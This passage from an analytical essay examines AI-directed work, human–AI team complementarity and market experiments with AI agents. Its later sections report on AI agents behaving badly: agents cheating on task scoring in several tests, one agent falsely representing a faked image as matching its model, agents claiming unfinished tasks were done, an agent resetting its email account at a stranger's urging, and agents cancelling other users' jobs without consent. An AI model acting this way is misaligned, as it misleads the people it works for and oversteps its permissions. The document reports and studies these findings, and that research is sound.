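Office workers can be in a similar position. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of staff in healthcare, finance and management, describes bank employees whose job included telling customers what an automated system had decided about their loans. In the study's terms, an AI has a "manager" role when its output becomes the default instruction that people organise their work around. This can happen without any formal change if colleagues expect one another to follow the software.

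These systems show that people can work under software, but the software does less than a super-agent would. The company still chooses the business, sets the targets and usually keeps human managers for cases the software cannot handle. A super-agent would be given a goal and a budget and work out for itself which jobs are needed. The AI-run shop Andon Market is closer to a super-agent.

The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person directed by a machine a "reverse centaur". A centaur has a human head and a horse's body, so it stands for a person who uses a machine. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head and the person does its physical work. One of Doctorow's examples is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that track where the driver looks.

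A reverse centaur can still pass the usual test for a centaur team, which is whether the pair does better than either would alone. The super-agent cannot put up a stand, and the builder may not be able to plan sixty of them, so they do better together even though the super-agent makes the decisions. Better results from a human–AI pair are not evidence that the person is in charge or that the job is a good one.

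Workers who follow an AI system's instructions can also fail to report problems they notice. A steward might notice that a stand on the plan blocks an emergency exit. The super-agent will pay when the photograph matches the plan, so the steward earns nothing by reporting this and may lose the shift by objecting. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation to describe a difference in status or skill so large that the junior person stays silent. They want agents to ask for such objections and to avoid micromanaging people. They also suggest giving some tasks to groups, or passing them through qualified human intermediaries, so that workers keep their ties to one another.

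### Robots could cut the period short

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) doubts that there is much of a gap between thinking and physical work. An AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at mechanical engineering and animation, and Binder argues that the same skills would let it operate a robot. The hardware has been good enough for decades, since people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Robots lacked a cheap and competent operator. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

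Even so, Binder expects the change to take years, because the economy has few robots and few machine tools to make them. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. If Binder is right, AI systems would still direct human labour, but for a shorter period.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how quickly production of humanoid robots could grow. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. The nearest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. World output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers bought all of it. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.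 If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, provided that most of the expansion went to plan.

Billions of people do physical work. If factories made 10 million capable humanoids in 2031 and doubled their output every year, and each robot did the work of three people, robots would replace a billion workers during 2036. Other kinds of robot would shorten the period in which AI systems need people for physical work. So would an AI that ran the factories better than people do, which Denain and Rivière leave out of their estimate. In AI 2027, which includes such an AI, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A delay in making robots useful would lengthen the period. On these figures, it would last between a few years and a decade or more, long enough to matter to people looking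 for work.

The period also requires an AI that can manage a project, and developing one may take longer than supporters of the idea think. Binder says attempts to automate his own job have failed.

### People or owners could say no

Most Americans say they do not want an AI boss. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, found that 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports that the answers were similar across incomes and types of job, and that 82% of Generation Z, who use AI most fluently, were unwilling. In a separate poll, YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 55% said they would definitely not let an AI decide without human review whether they got a job.

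Poll answers may not predict what people do when they need work. Ride-hailing drivers already take their tasks from software. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI, so employers have already made that choice for many people. A single project would also need only a few willing workers. If 200 people in the region take event shifts and 15% of them are willing, that is 30 people, and the fair needs only eight builders and four stewards.

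Refusal does much more damage to the tenfold estimate, which depends on most manual workers accepting direction. If only 15% accepted and they became six times as productive, from better guidance and better-run firms together, total output would be

0.85 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.75

times what it was before, instead of six times. Davidson and Hadshar accept that people may choose to stop, and that higher output might cost workers some of their freedom.

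Binder thinks regulation can delay full automation but not prevent it, because a state or country that allowed it would grow rich while its neighbours fell behind. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race. Their citizens might also find it harder to refuse an AI supervisor. But competition between countries is strongest for goods that can cross a border. A furniture factory with human managers may lose its customers to an AI-run factory abroad, but the stewards at a local fair have no foreign rivals, so a law requiring them to have a human manager could last.

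Owners may keep human managers even if no law requires it. If a foreman costs $300 a day and leads ten builders, replacing the foreman saves $30 per builder per day. If one builder walks off the site over a quarrel the software could not settle, the firm may lose more than that day's savings. Owners may also want to keep the decisions for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge separately how much of the work an AI should do, how far it should lead, and who should have the final say. An owner could let an agent draw up every rota and still decide whom to hire and dismiss.

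Supporters of this path can reply that a human manager may remain in name only. A foreman who reads out the super-agent's instructions satisfies a worker who refuses an AI supervisor, and perhaps a law that requires a human one. Whether the foreman really manages depends on how often he or she changes an instruction, and on what happens to the foreman if the change costs the owner money.

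## How long does a person still improve the result?

A foreman who changes a super-agent's instructions earns the wage only if the changes improve the work. People who expect lasting human–AI teams and people who expect AI-directed labour disagree mainly about how long such changes will keep helping. The usual precedent is chess, where for some years a player with a computer seems to have been stronger than either alone.

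### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he introduced advanced chess, in which a player consults an engine, a program that searches for the best move. Another format, freestyle chess, let teams combine several people and several engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, that the engine was meant to calculate and catch blunders while the person judged the position and planned ahead. Looking back in 2010, Kasparov thought a team could make up for weaker chess by handling its engines well. If so, people could still improve the result after a machine had beaten the best human player.

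The end of this period is much harder to date than its beginning. Ciancarini and Pareschi give no year for it and describe a gradual change as engines grew stronger. They cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues that compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Once strong engines took part, a player's own chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines mattered more. This finding does not establish when teams stopped beating engines.

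A small advantage is also hard to detect. Suppose a team scores 52% against an engine playing alone, and two thirds of the games end in draws. Telling this apart from luck would take more than 800 games, and the engine would have to stay the same throughout. Any exact year given for the end of centaur chess is therefore somewhat doubtful.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, with complementarity, its gain over the better of the two partners. If a person solves 50 problems out of 100 alone and 85 with an AI, augmentation is 35. If the AI solves 90 alone, complementarity is −5, because the team solves five fewer problems than the AI does by itself.

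A person can make the result worse even when they are good at spotting mistakes. If an engine finds the best move in 95 positions out of 100, a player who corrects three of its five mistakes but overrules four of its good moves lowers the total to 94. As the engine improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves to spoil.

Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that people can still be useful elsewhere, for example in setting goals or choosing engines. But a program can also learn to choose engines.

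Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that software was in its centaur phase, which "may be very brief". Anthropic sells coding agents, so it benefits if customers believe this. Chess gives the forecast some support, but a chess engine has the whole position and a fixed definition of winning, while a programmer often knows things about the customer that are not in the code.

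### The window between helping and replacing

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how much this kind of private knowledge matters. In their model, a person estimates something uncertain, such as how many visitors will come to the furniture fair, by combining their own information with an estimate from an AI.

In the model, the precision of a source of information is one divided by the variance of its errors, so halving the variance doubles the precision. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI bases its estimate on ten facts and the organiser knows six of them, λ is 0.6.

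The person in the model makes one mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. The organiser treats the AI's estimate as a separate opinion, so the six shared facts count twice. The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, such as attendance in past years, and τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the person's own information and the AI's. The last term is the penalty for overlap. With no overlap, it is zero and the person combines the two sources perfectly.

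Comparing these errors gives two thresholds. The AI starts to help the person when

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The AI does better when left alone once

τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

Complementarity exists only between the two thresholds. The table shows the thresholds when τ₀ and τ_H are equal, with the AI's precision given as a multiple of the person's.

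| Overlap | AI starts to help the person at | AI does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any precision | 2.56 |
| 50% | any precision | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | no window | 1.00 |

With an overlap of 25%, the AI can be more than twice as precise as the person before the person makes the result worse. With an overlap of 70%, an AI only slightly better than the person should work alone.

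For example, suppose that estimates based on past attendance are typically off by 100 visitors, and so are estimates based on the organiser's own information. Combining the two reduces the organiser's typical error to 71. An AI with 0.8 times the organiser's precision and an overlap of 60% is off by 75 alone, but the organiser is off by only 69 with its help. A newer AI with 1.5 times the organiser's precision is off by 63 alone, while the organiser is off by 66 with its help.

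Amin and colleagues prove that a person who combined the information perfectly would always improve the result, but the improvement can be tiny. Once the AI in this example is 1.5 times as precise as the organiser, it has nine tenths of what the organiser knows. Using the remaining tenth perfectly would reduce the typical error by less than one visitor.

Their medical example shows how valuable independent information can be. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, on separate evidence, it is 83%, which may be enough to start treatment. But if the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes it for independent confirmation would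 believe the chance is 83%, and most of the patients treated on that basis would be healthy.

According to the model, the AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. Either condition could fail. Training could teach people to count shared facts only once, and an interface could show them only what they don't already know. People can also learn from the machines. In an experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, four grandmasters played better after studying ideas that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

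The overlap may change too. Amin and colleagues treat it as fixed for each trade, because a better AI draws more facts from the same pool of sources, but they note that the pool can grow. For example, an agent with a camera in the exhibition hall could see the blocked loading door that only the organiser had known about.

### What tests of human–AI teams found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered many experiments on people working with AI. As Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise it, people did better on average with AI than without it, but the teams did not beat the better of the two partners working alone. Those experiments are older than the agents of 2026, though more recent tests have had much the same result and help to explain it.

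Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI models to predict which new products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds inventions. In autumn 2025 they chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money, so neither people nor models could look up the results. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Together, 346 managers made the same 870 comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

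The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the money actually raised, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance. The best investor reached 0.45, and the managers as a group reached 0.19. Adding the best investor's ranking to the model's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Combining two strong models gave 0.77, though the small gain over 0.74 could be luck.

The people in this test had little chance to contribute anything of their own. Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, and nobody could phone an inventor or try a prototype. In the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, the overlap was about as high as it can be, so the window for teams was probably closed from the start. The team's ranking was also just an average of two rankings made separately, without discussion. Although the managers ranked the projects badly overall, their five favourites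 raised 85% of what the true top five raised, matching several leading models. The best investor's five raised 50%. The managers' mistakes were mostly among mediocre projects, where they would cost an investor little.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, including reading long texts, checking facts, answering science questions and spotting deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. A program then picked the human or the AI answer to each question, depending on how confident each was. On 952 test questions, majority votes among the people were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the combination 69.3%.

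That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to rule out luck. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a program that always knew when to ask a person would have reached only about 78%. The actual program achieved very little of this possible gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than a coin toss.

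Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least sure. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17 points on questions the AI got right and only about 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People improved mostly by accepting good advice rather than by rejecting bad advice.

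In another version, the AI split each question into parts and gave people only the parts it was unsure of. This worked well for long texts but failed at detecting deception, because the AI split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and left out the question of whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

These participants were ordinary members of the public, and experts might have caught more of the AI's errors. But GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which make fewer errors for people to catch.

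People and AI often make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know exactly how good the AI is and wants to be certain that using it will help. For forecasts scored by squared error, they prove that such a guarantee exists only if

γ < δ × n

where γ is the largest covariance that the person's and the AI's errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's forecast might have with the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and n is 0.2, the shared error has to stay below 0.1. For a better forecaster, with n at 0.1, it has to stay below 0.05. The more expert the person, the harder it is to be sure that the AI will help.

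Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on forecasts of real events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. Some of the 0.96 probably reflects events that nobody could predict, since two forecasters who always say 50% make identical errors. The researchers also tried prompts that told the model to be contrarian or to look for what people had missed. Only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative. It reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the person's forecasts alone, which is a modest augmentation.

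### Work that agents finish alone

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan, which are larger pieces of work than forecasts or test questions. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

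In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure covered 218 of the 240 projects, and the rate would be 14.6% if the agent had failed the other 22. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Two other models released in 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 8.3% and 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate is probably higher now.

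The rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but some of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them. Agents in an ordinary company may not have all this, but a company that wants to replace freelancers can provide it, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what agents can do.

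A success rate of 16% is still too low to make agents a good first choice for every job. The average project paid $600, and Fable 5's budget was up to $150 per project. At that rate, a client who tries the agent first spends up to $150 per project to save an average of $95 in project fees. If the agent uses its whole budget, the client comes out ahead only when the success rate is above 25%, even if checking the work costs nothing. A person who can predict which jobs the agent will complete is therefore valuable, even though they may do none of the jobs themselves.

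People are also still needed to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file in the right software, which today's agents do poorly. This fits Catalini and colleagues' warning that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Even so, the critic agent improved the work before the judges saw it, so AI checks are useful even when they can't replace human ones.

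The time a project had taken professionals did not predict whether an agent could do it, and agents did at least as well on long projects as on short ones. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they don't apply to this kind of work. For example, an agent may produce a large drawing in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

How well AI performs depends heavily on the kind of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the index with two similar tests in February 2026, when the top score on the index was 4%. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, the best model scored 30%. On GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing from 44 occupations, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time.

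In all three tests, the agent gets one brief and delivers one result, so the client cannot change the brief or answer a question halfway through. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents scored almost perfectly, people in these trades would still have work, mostly planning, delegating and checking. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists physical work and direct contact with clients among its exclusions, and both are among the things a fair organiser spends most of the day on.

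*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of Epoch's tests of AI models on its own staff's work. The best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A draft that earns 65% can greatly help someone who knows what is wrong with the rest, but it is not much use to a client who doesn't.

The Remote Labor Index tests the agent alone, so it cannot show whether a team would do better. On the 84% of projects that Fable 5 failed, a professional might finish the agent's draft in half the usual time, or might be quicker starting again. A professional might also have improved the 16% that it passed. If fewer projects needed a person, the case for lasting teams would be weaker, but we still wouldn't know whether the people still involved were adding much.

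### How people divide the work in practice

People's use of AI also shows where they think their own effort is worthwhile. Anthropic studies this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. A mid-2026 report rates how much people let Claude decide for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the company's chat and office products.

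About two thirds of this gap arose because people left more to Claude for the same kind of task. When people wrote a blog post with Claude, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one instruction. The gap shrank but remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. So how much people delegate depends on the product as well as on the AI's ability, and a company can move its customers from teamwork to delegation by redesigning the interface.

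People stay more involved in better-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic regards this as a sign that AI is helping these workers more than replacing them. That may be right, but the figures do not measure whether the extra turns improved the result. Users may have been adding knowledge or correcting repeated mistakes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being seen to help workers.

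The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the results represent keen users better than the workforce as a whole.

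### Which kinds of work keep a place for people

People add the least when forecasting or classifying from documents that an AI can read as well as they can. On the Kickstarter projects, the best investor made the best model's forecast worse, and in Xu and colleagues' study even a very good way of choosing between answers could have gained only about nine points. Stronger models will have shrunk that margin. A law requiring a person to approve such decisions may still be worthwhile because it makes someone accountable, but it will probably make the decisions less accurate if that person often overrules the AI.

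Amin and colleagues' model gives a strong reason to expect human–AI teams to last longer when the person has information that the AI lacks, as the organiser does after visiting the hall or talking to two exhibitors who have quarrelled. The direct evidence is thin because most tests give both sides the same information to make the comparison fair. The closest thing to an exception in Xu and colleagues' study is a set of conversations in which one side may have a hidden agenda. People scored 83.3% on this set and the AI scored 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60, but they made different mistakes, with people better at noticing social manipulation and the AI better at noticing technical threats.

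Creative and design projects still need people most of the time, if only to reject what the agent produces. Agents' results have also changed fastest in these projects, and a career plan based on the 2.5% figure from October 2025 would have needed revising by the following summer.

Software falls between these cases. Agents write a great deal of code, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much smaller rise in software releases, which suggests that people are still needed to decide what to build and to check it. Amodei's prediction of a "very brief" period is believable for writing code to a clear specification, because a computer can test the result and METR's measurements show rapid progress on such tasks. It is much less convincing for deciding what the customer needs, since that depends on information the customer may not have told anyone yet.

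None of these studies counts the cost of the person's time, so a person can pass every test of complementarity and still not be worth hiring. In the visitor example, the organiser working with the weaker AI had a typical error of 69 visitors, compared with 75 for the AI alone. If each visitor of error costs the caterer $10, the organiser's judgement saves about $60, which would pay for an hour or two of the organiser's time but not a day.

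## Do unsafe agents win? Experiments and incidents

If an organiser's judgement is not worth a day's pay, the association will leave more of the fair to agents and rely on the market to supply good ones. If the crowding-out argument is right, the market will fail to do so. A full test of the argument would let buyers choose between safe and unsafe agents and let sellers that lost money leave the market. Each experiment so far covers only part of this test.

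### Sellers who know more than their buyers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market rather like car repair, in which only the seller knows whether the buyer's problem is big or small. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Half the problems were big. A thorough repair cost the seller $6 and fixed any problem, while a quick repair cost $2 and fixed only small ones. A repair that worked was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market kept $1.60.

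A seller that cares only about profit does the quick repair every time and charges the thorough price, P. The repair then works half the time, so the buyer expects to gain

0.5 × 10 − P = 5 − P

and should pay no more than $3.40. GPT-5.1 sellers with no particular goal asked for $8 on average. In 50 markets that lasted a single round, no buyer bought anything from them.

Buyers also avoided sellers that Erlei and Meub had told to care about fairness, even though these sellers would hardly ever have skimped on a repair. At their prices, a completely honest seller would have left the buyer about $4 better off. Good sellers lost trade, much as adverse selection predicts. Without any special rules, buyers went only to sellers told to maximise everyone's combined earnings, and these sellers priced repairs so low that they lost money.

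Making sellers liable for fixing whatever was wrong solved the problem, and every buyer bought. Profit-seeking sellers still charged the price of a thorough repair for a quick one, but the repairs worked. Requiring sellers to charge for the repair they had actually done was less effective, because it attracted buyers to the sellers with no particular goal, which then did the quick repair regardless.

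Repeated dealing brought trade back without making sellers honest. In markets that ran for 16 rounds, profit-seeking sellers cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost all buyers bought. The sellers still did the quick repair on nearly every big problem, while human sellers in an earlier version of the game did so 73% of the time. Letting buyers recognise sellers from one round to the next had inconsistent effects. It raised buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no particular goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximise their own profit. Buyers who stayed away throughout would have made $102. Each buyer knew only its own history, so shared reviews might have worked better.

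Trade also became concentrated. Sellers with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the human version, because the buying agents mostly chose by price. A single large seller is easier to find and sue than many small ones, but its mistakes affect almost everyone.

Honesty cost the sellers money. Without reputations, a seller with no particular goal earned about $2 a round, while one told to be fair earned about nothing. Fair sellers would have had more reason to leave the market, but no seller could. All four sellers in a market also had the same instructions, so honest sellers never competed with cheats. GPT-5.1, which is a year old, played both the buyers and the sellers.

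### People choosing among good and bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how human buyers cope with unreliable AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI*. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a skin mark looked cancerous or a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems had the same high label as the good ones.

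Earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table shows how often an AI system would be right if a participant picked it at random or from those with a high label.

| Bad systems out of ten | Picked at random | Picked by label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The imperfect label turns delegation from a mistake into a good idea when six systems are bad, but it does not help enough when nine are. The results followed this pattern. Labels gave participants about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but brought no clear gain when nine were. People with labels did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems.

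Even when nine in ten systems were bad, participants given no label or a partial one still delegated about a third of their decisions. The crowding-out argument depends on buyers lowering their offers as quality declines, since otherwise the price doesn't fall. If buyers react too weakly, bad sellers can keep selling, but good sellers also have more time before the price drops below their costs.

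Another group could see which system was good but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though that system was right nine times in ten. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Good sellers can therefore lose business because some customers prefer to do the work themselves.

Erlei and colleagues kept the price and the supply of systems fixed, so their experiment could not show good sellers leaving. They also replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could go back to one that had worked well. A right answer earned ten cents, and people might be more careful about a $100 ticket agent.

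Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives evidence on hidden differences in agent quality from trade in real goods. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people Opus and others the weaker Haiku. Opus got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

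Colleagues who meet to hand over a snowboard have little reason to cheat, though, and Haiku was a weaker negotiator rather than a harmful one. Chen and colleagues describe Project Swap, where trades fell short mainly because agents misread preferences, not because they were dishonest. Bad agents had no chance to drive out good ones in either trial.

### What price competition does to quality

A safe seller might stay in the market and simply stop spending on quality. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance platform on which this could happen. Eight language models and two simple programs bid for jobs over 100 rounds. In each round an agent could bid for work or train to improve its skills. Apart from some random variation, the platform ranked bids by

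R^0.6 × (b / p)^0.4

where R is the agent's reputation from 0 to 1, b the client's budget and p the bid. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids the whole budget loses to one with a reputation of 0.6 that bids less than 65% of it.

OpenAI's free model GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. It also had one of the best reputations. This cheap agent did good work, so its success is not evidence that price competition rewards bad agents.

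The platform's rules had a stronger effect. When Chiu and colleagues let agents see the previous round's winning prices, winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget, and agents tended to train less. When they tied pay to the quality of the work, a measure of the clients' benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Winning bids fell in every variation they tried, but the effect on training was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

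A few agents could dominate when jobs were alike and each agent could do several at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. In a simulation of 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, which let agents specialise. In the market with language models, the top two agents together held 29%, far from a monopoly.

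Chiu and colleagues call their platform a stylised testbed and warn against using its figures as forecasts. Most of the experiments simulated the quality of work from a skill number instead of having agents do real work. Reputations reflected that quality, nobody could fake a review, and no job could hurt an outsider.

### One agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied how agents affect people other than their own users. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In some runs each person had their own agent, and in others one coordinating agent served everyone.

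In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Anthropic's Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for one coordinator. Many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

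The OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times a run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced a better total result than runs of the same scenario without it. A customer who judged agents by the amount of work finished might therefore choose one that other users would complain about.

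When agents arranged a shared food order or holiday booking, at least one agent overrode somebody's request in 65% to 77% of runs, for example by adding food for a person who had asked for only a side dish. Many of these failures happened because an agent placed the order before reading its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

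In a simulated clinic, however, separate Opus 5 agents did better than the coordinator when the instructions about booking urgent patients were clearer, succeeding 95% of the time against 84%. Better design may therefore reduce a good deal of this harm. The study had no prices, and nobody could switch to another agent, so it does not show whether the aggressive agents would have gained customers. An AI judge decided which interference had lacked consent, and nobody checked its judgements against those of people.

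### How often agents cheat

Experiments with simulated goods don't show how agents behave with real email accounts and files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts and the ability to run any command on their machines. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to make them fail.

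In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests, it reset its email account and lost access to its mail. Other agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and some unsafe habits spread from one agent to another.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored the software makers' advice not to let strangers message an agent. The agents mostly acted on human instructions and usually asked for more guidance instead of acting on their own initiative.

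The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December that does estimate rates. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

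TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that even a small rate adds up, because agents meet such temptations many times a day. If an agent with a rate of 0.8% meets 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

At 4.1% the chance is 98%. But the test scenarios contain an opportunity to cheat by design, and ordinary work may offer fewer.

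Other testers also found that cheating is common, but their rates differ. On CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, the next best model had 39%, and Grok had 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A researcher on the project said that an instruction such as "do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Every leading model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

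These rates come from tests and do not include prices or sales, so they can't show whether the models that cheat most are gaining customers. OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest models, and their models also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. Buyers at the expensive end of the market, at least, do not seem to have to choose between ability and good behaviour.

### Criminals with better tools

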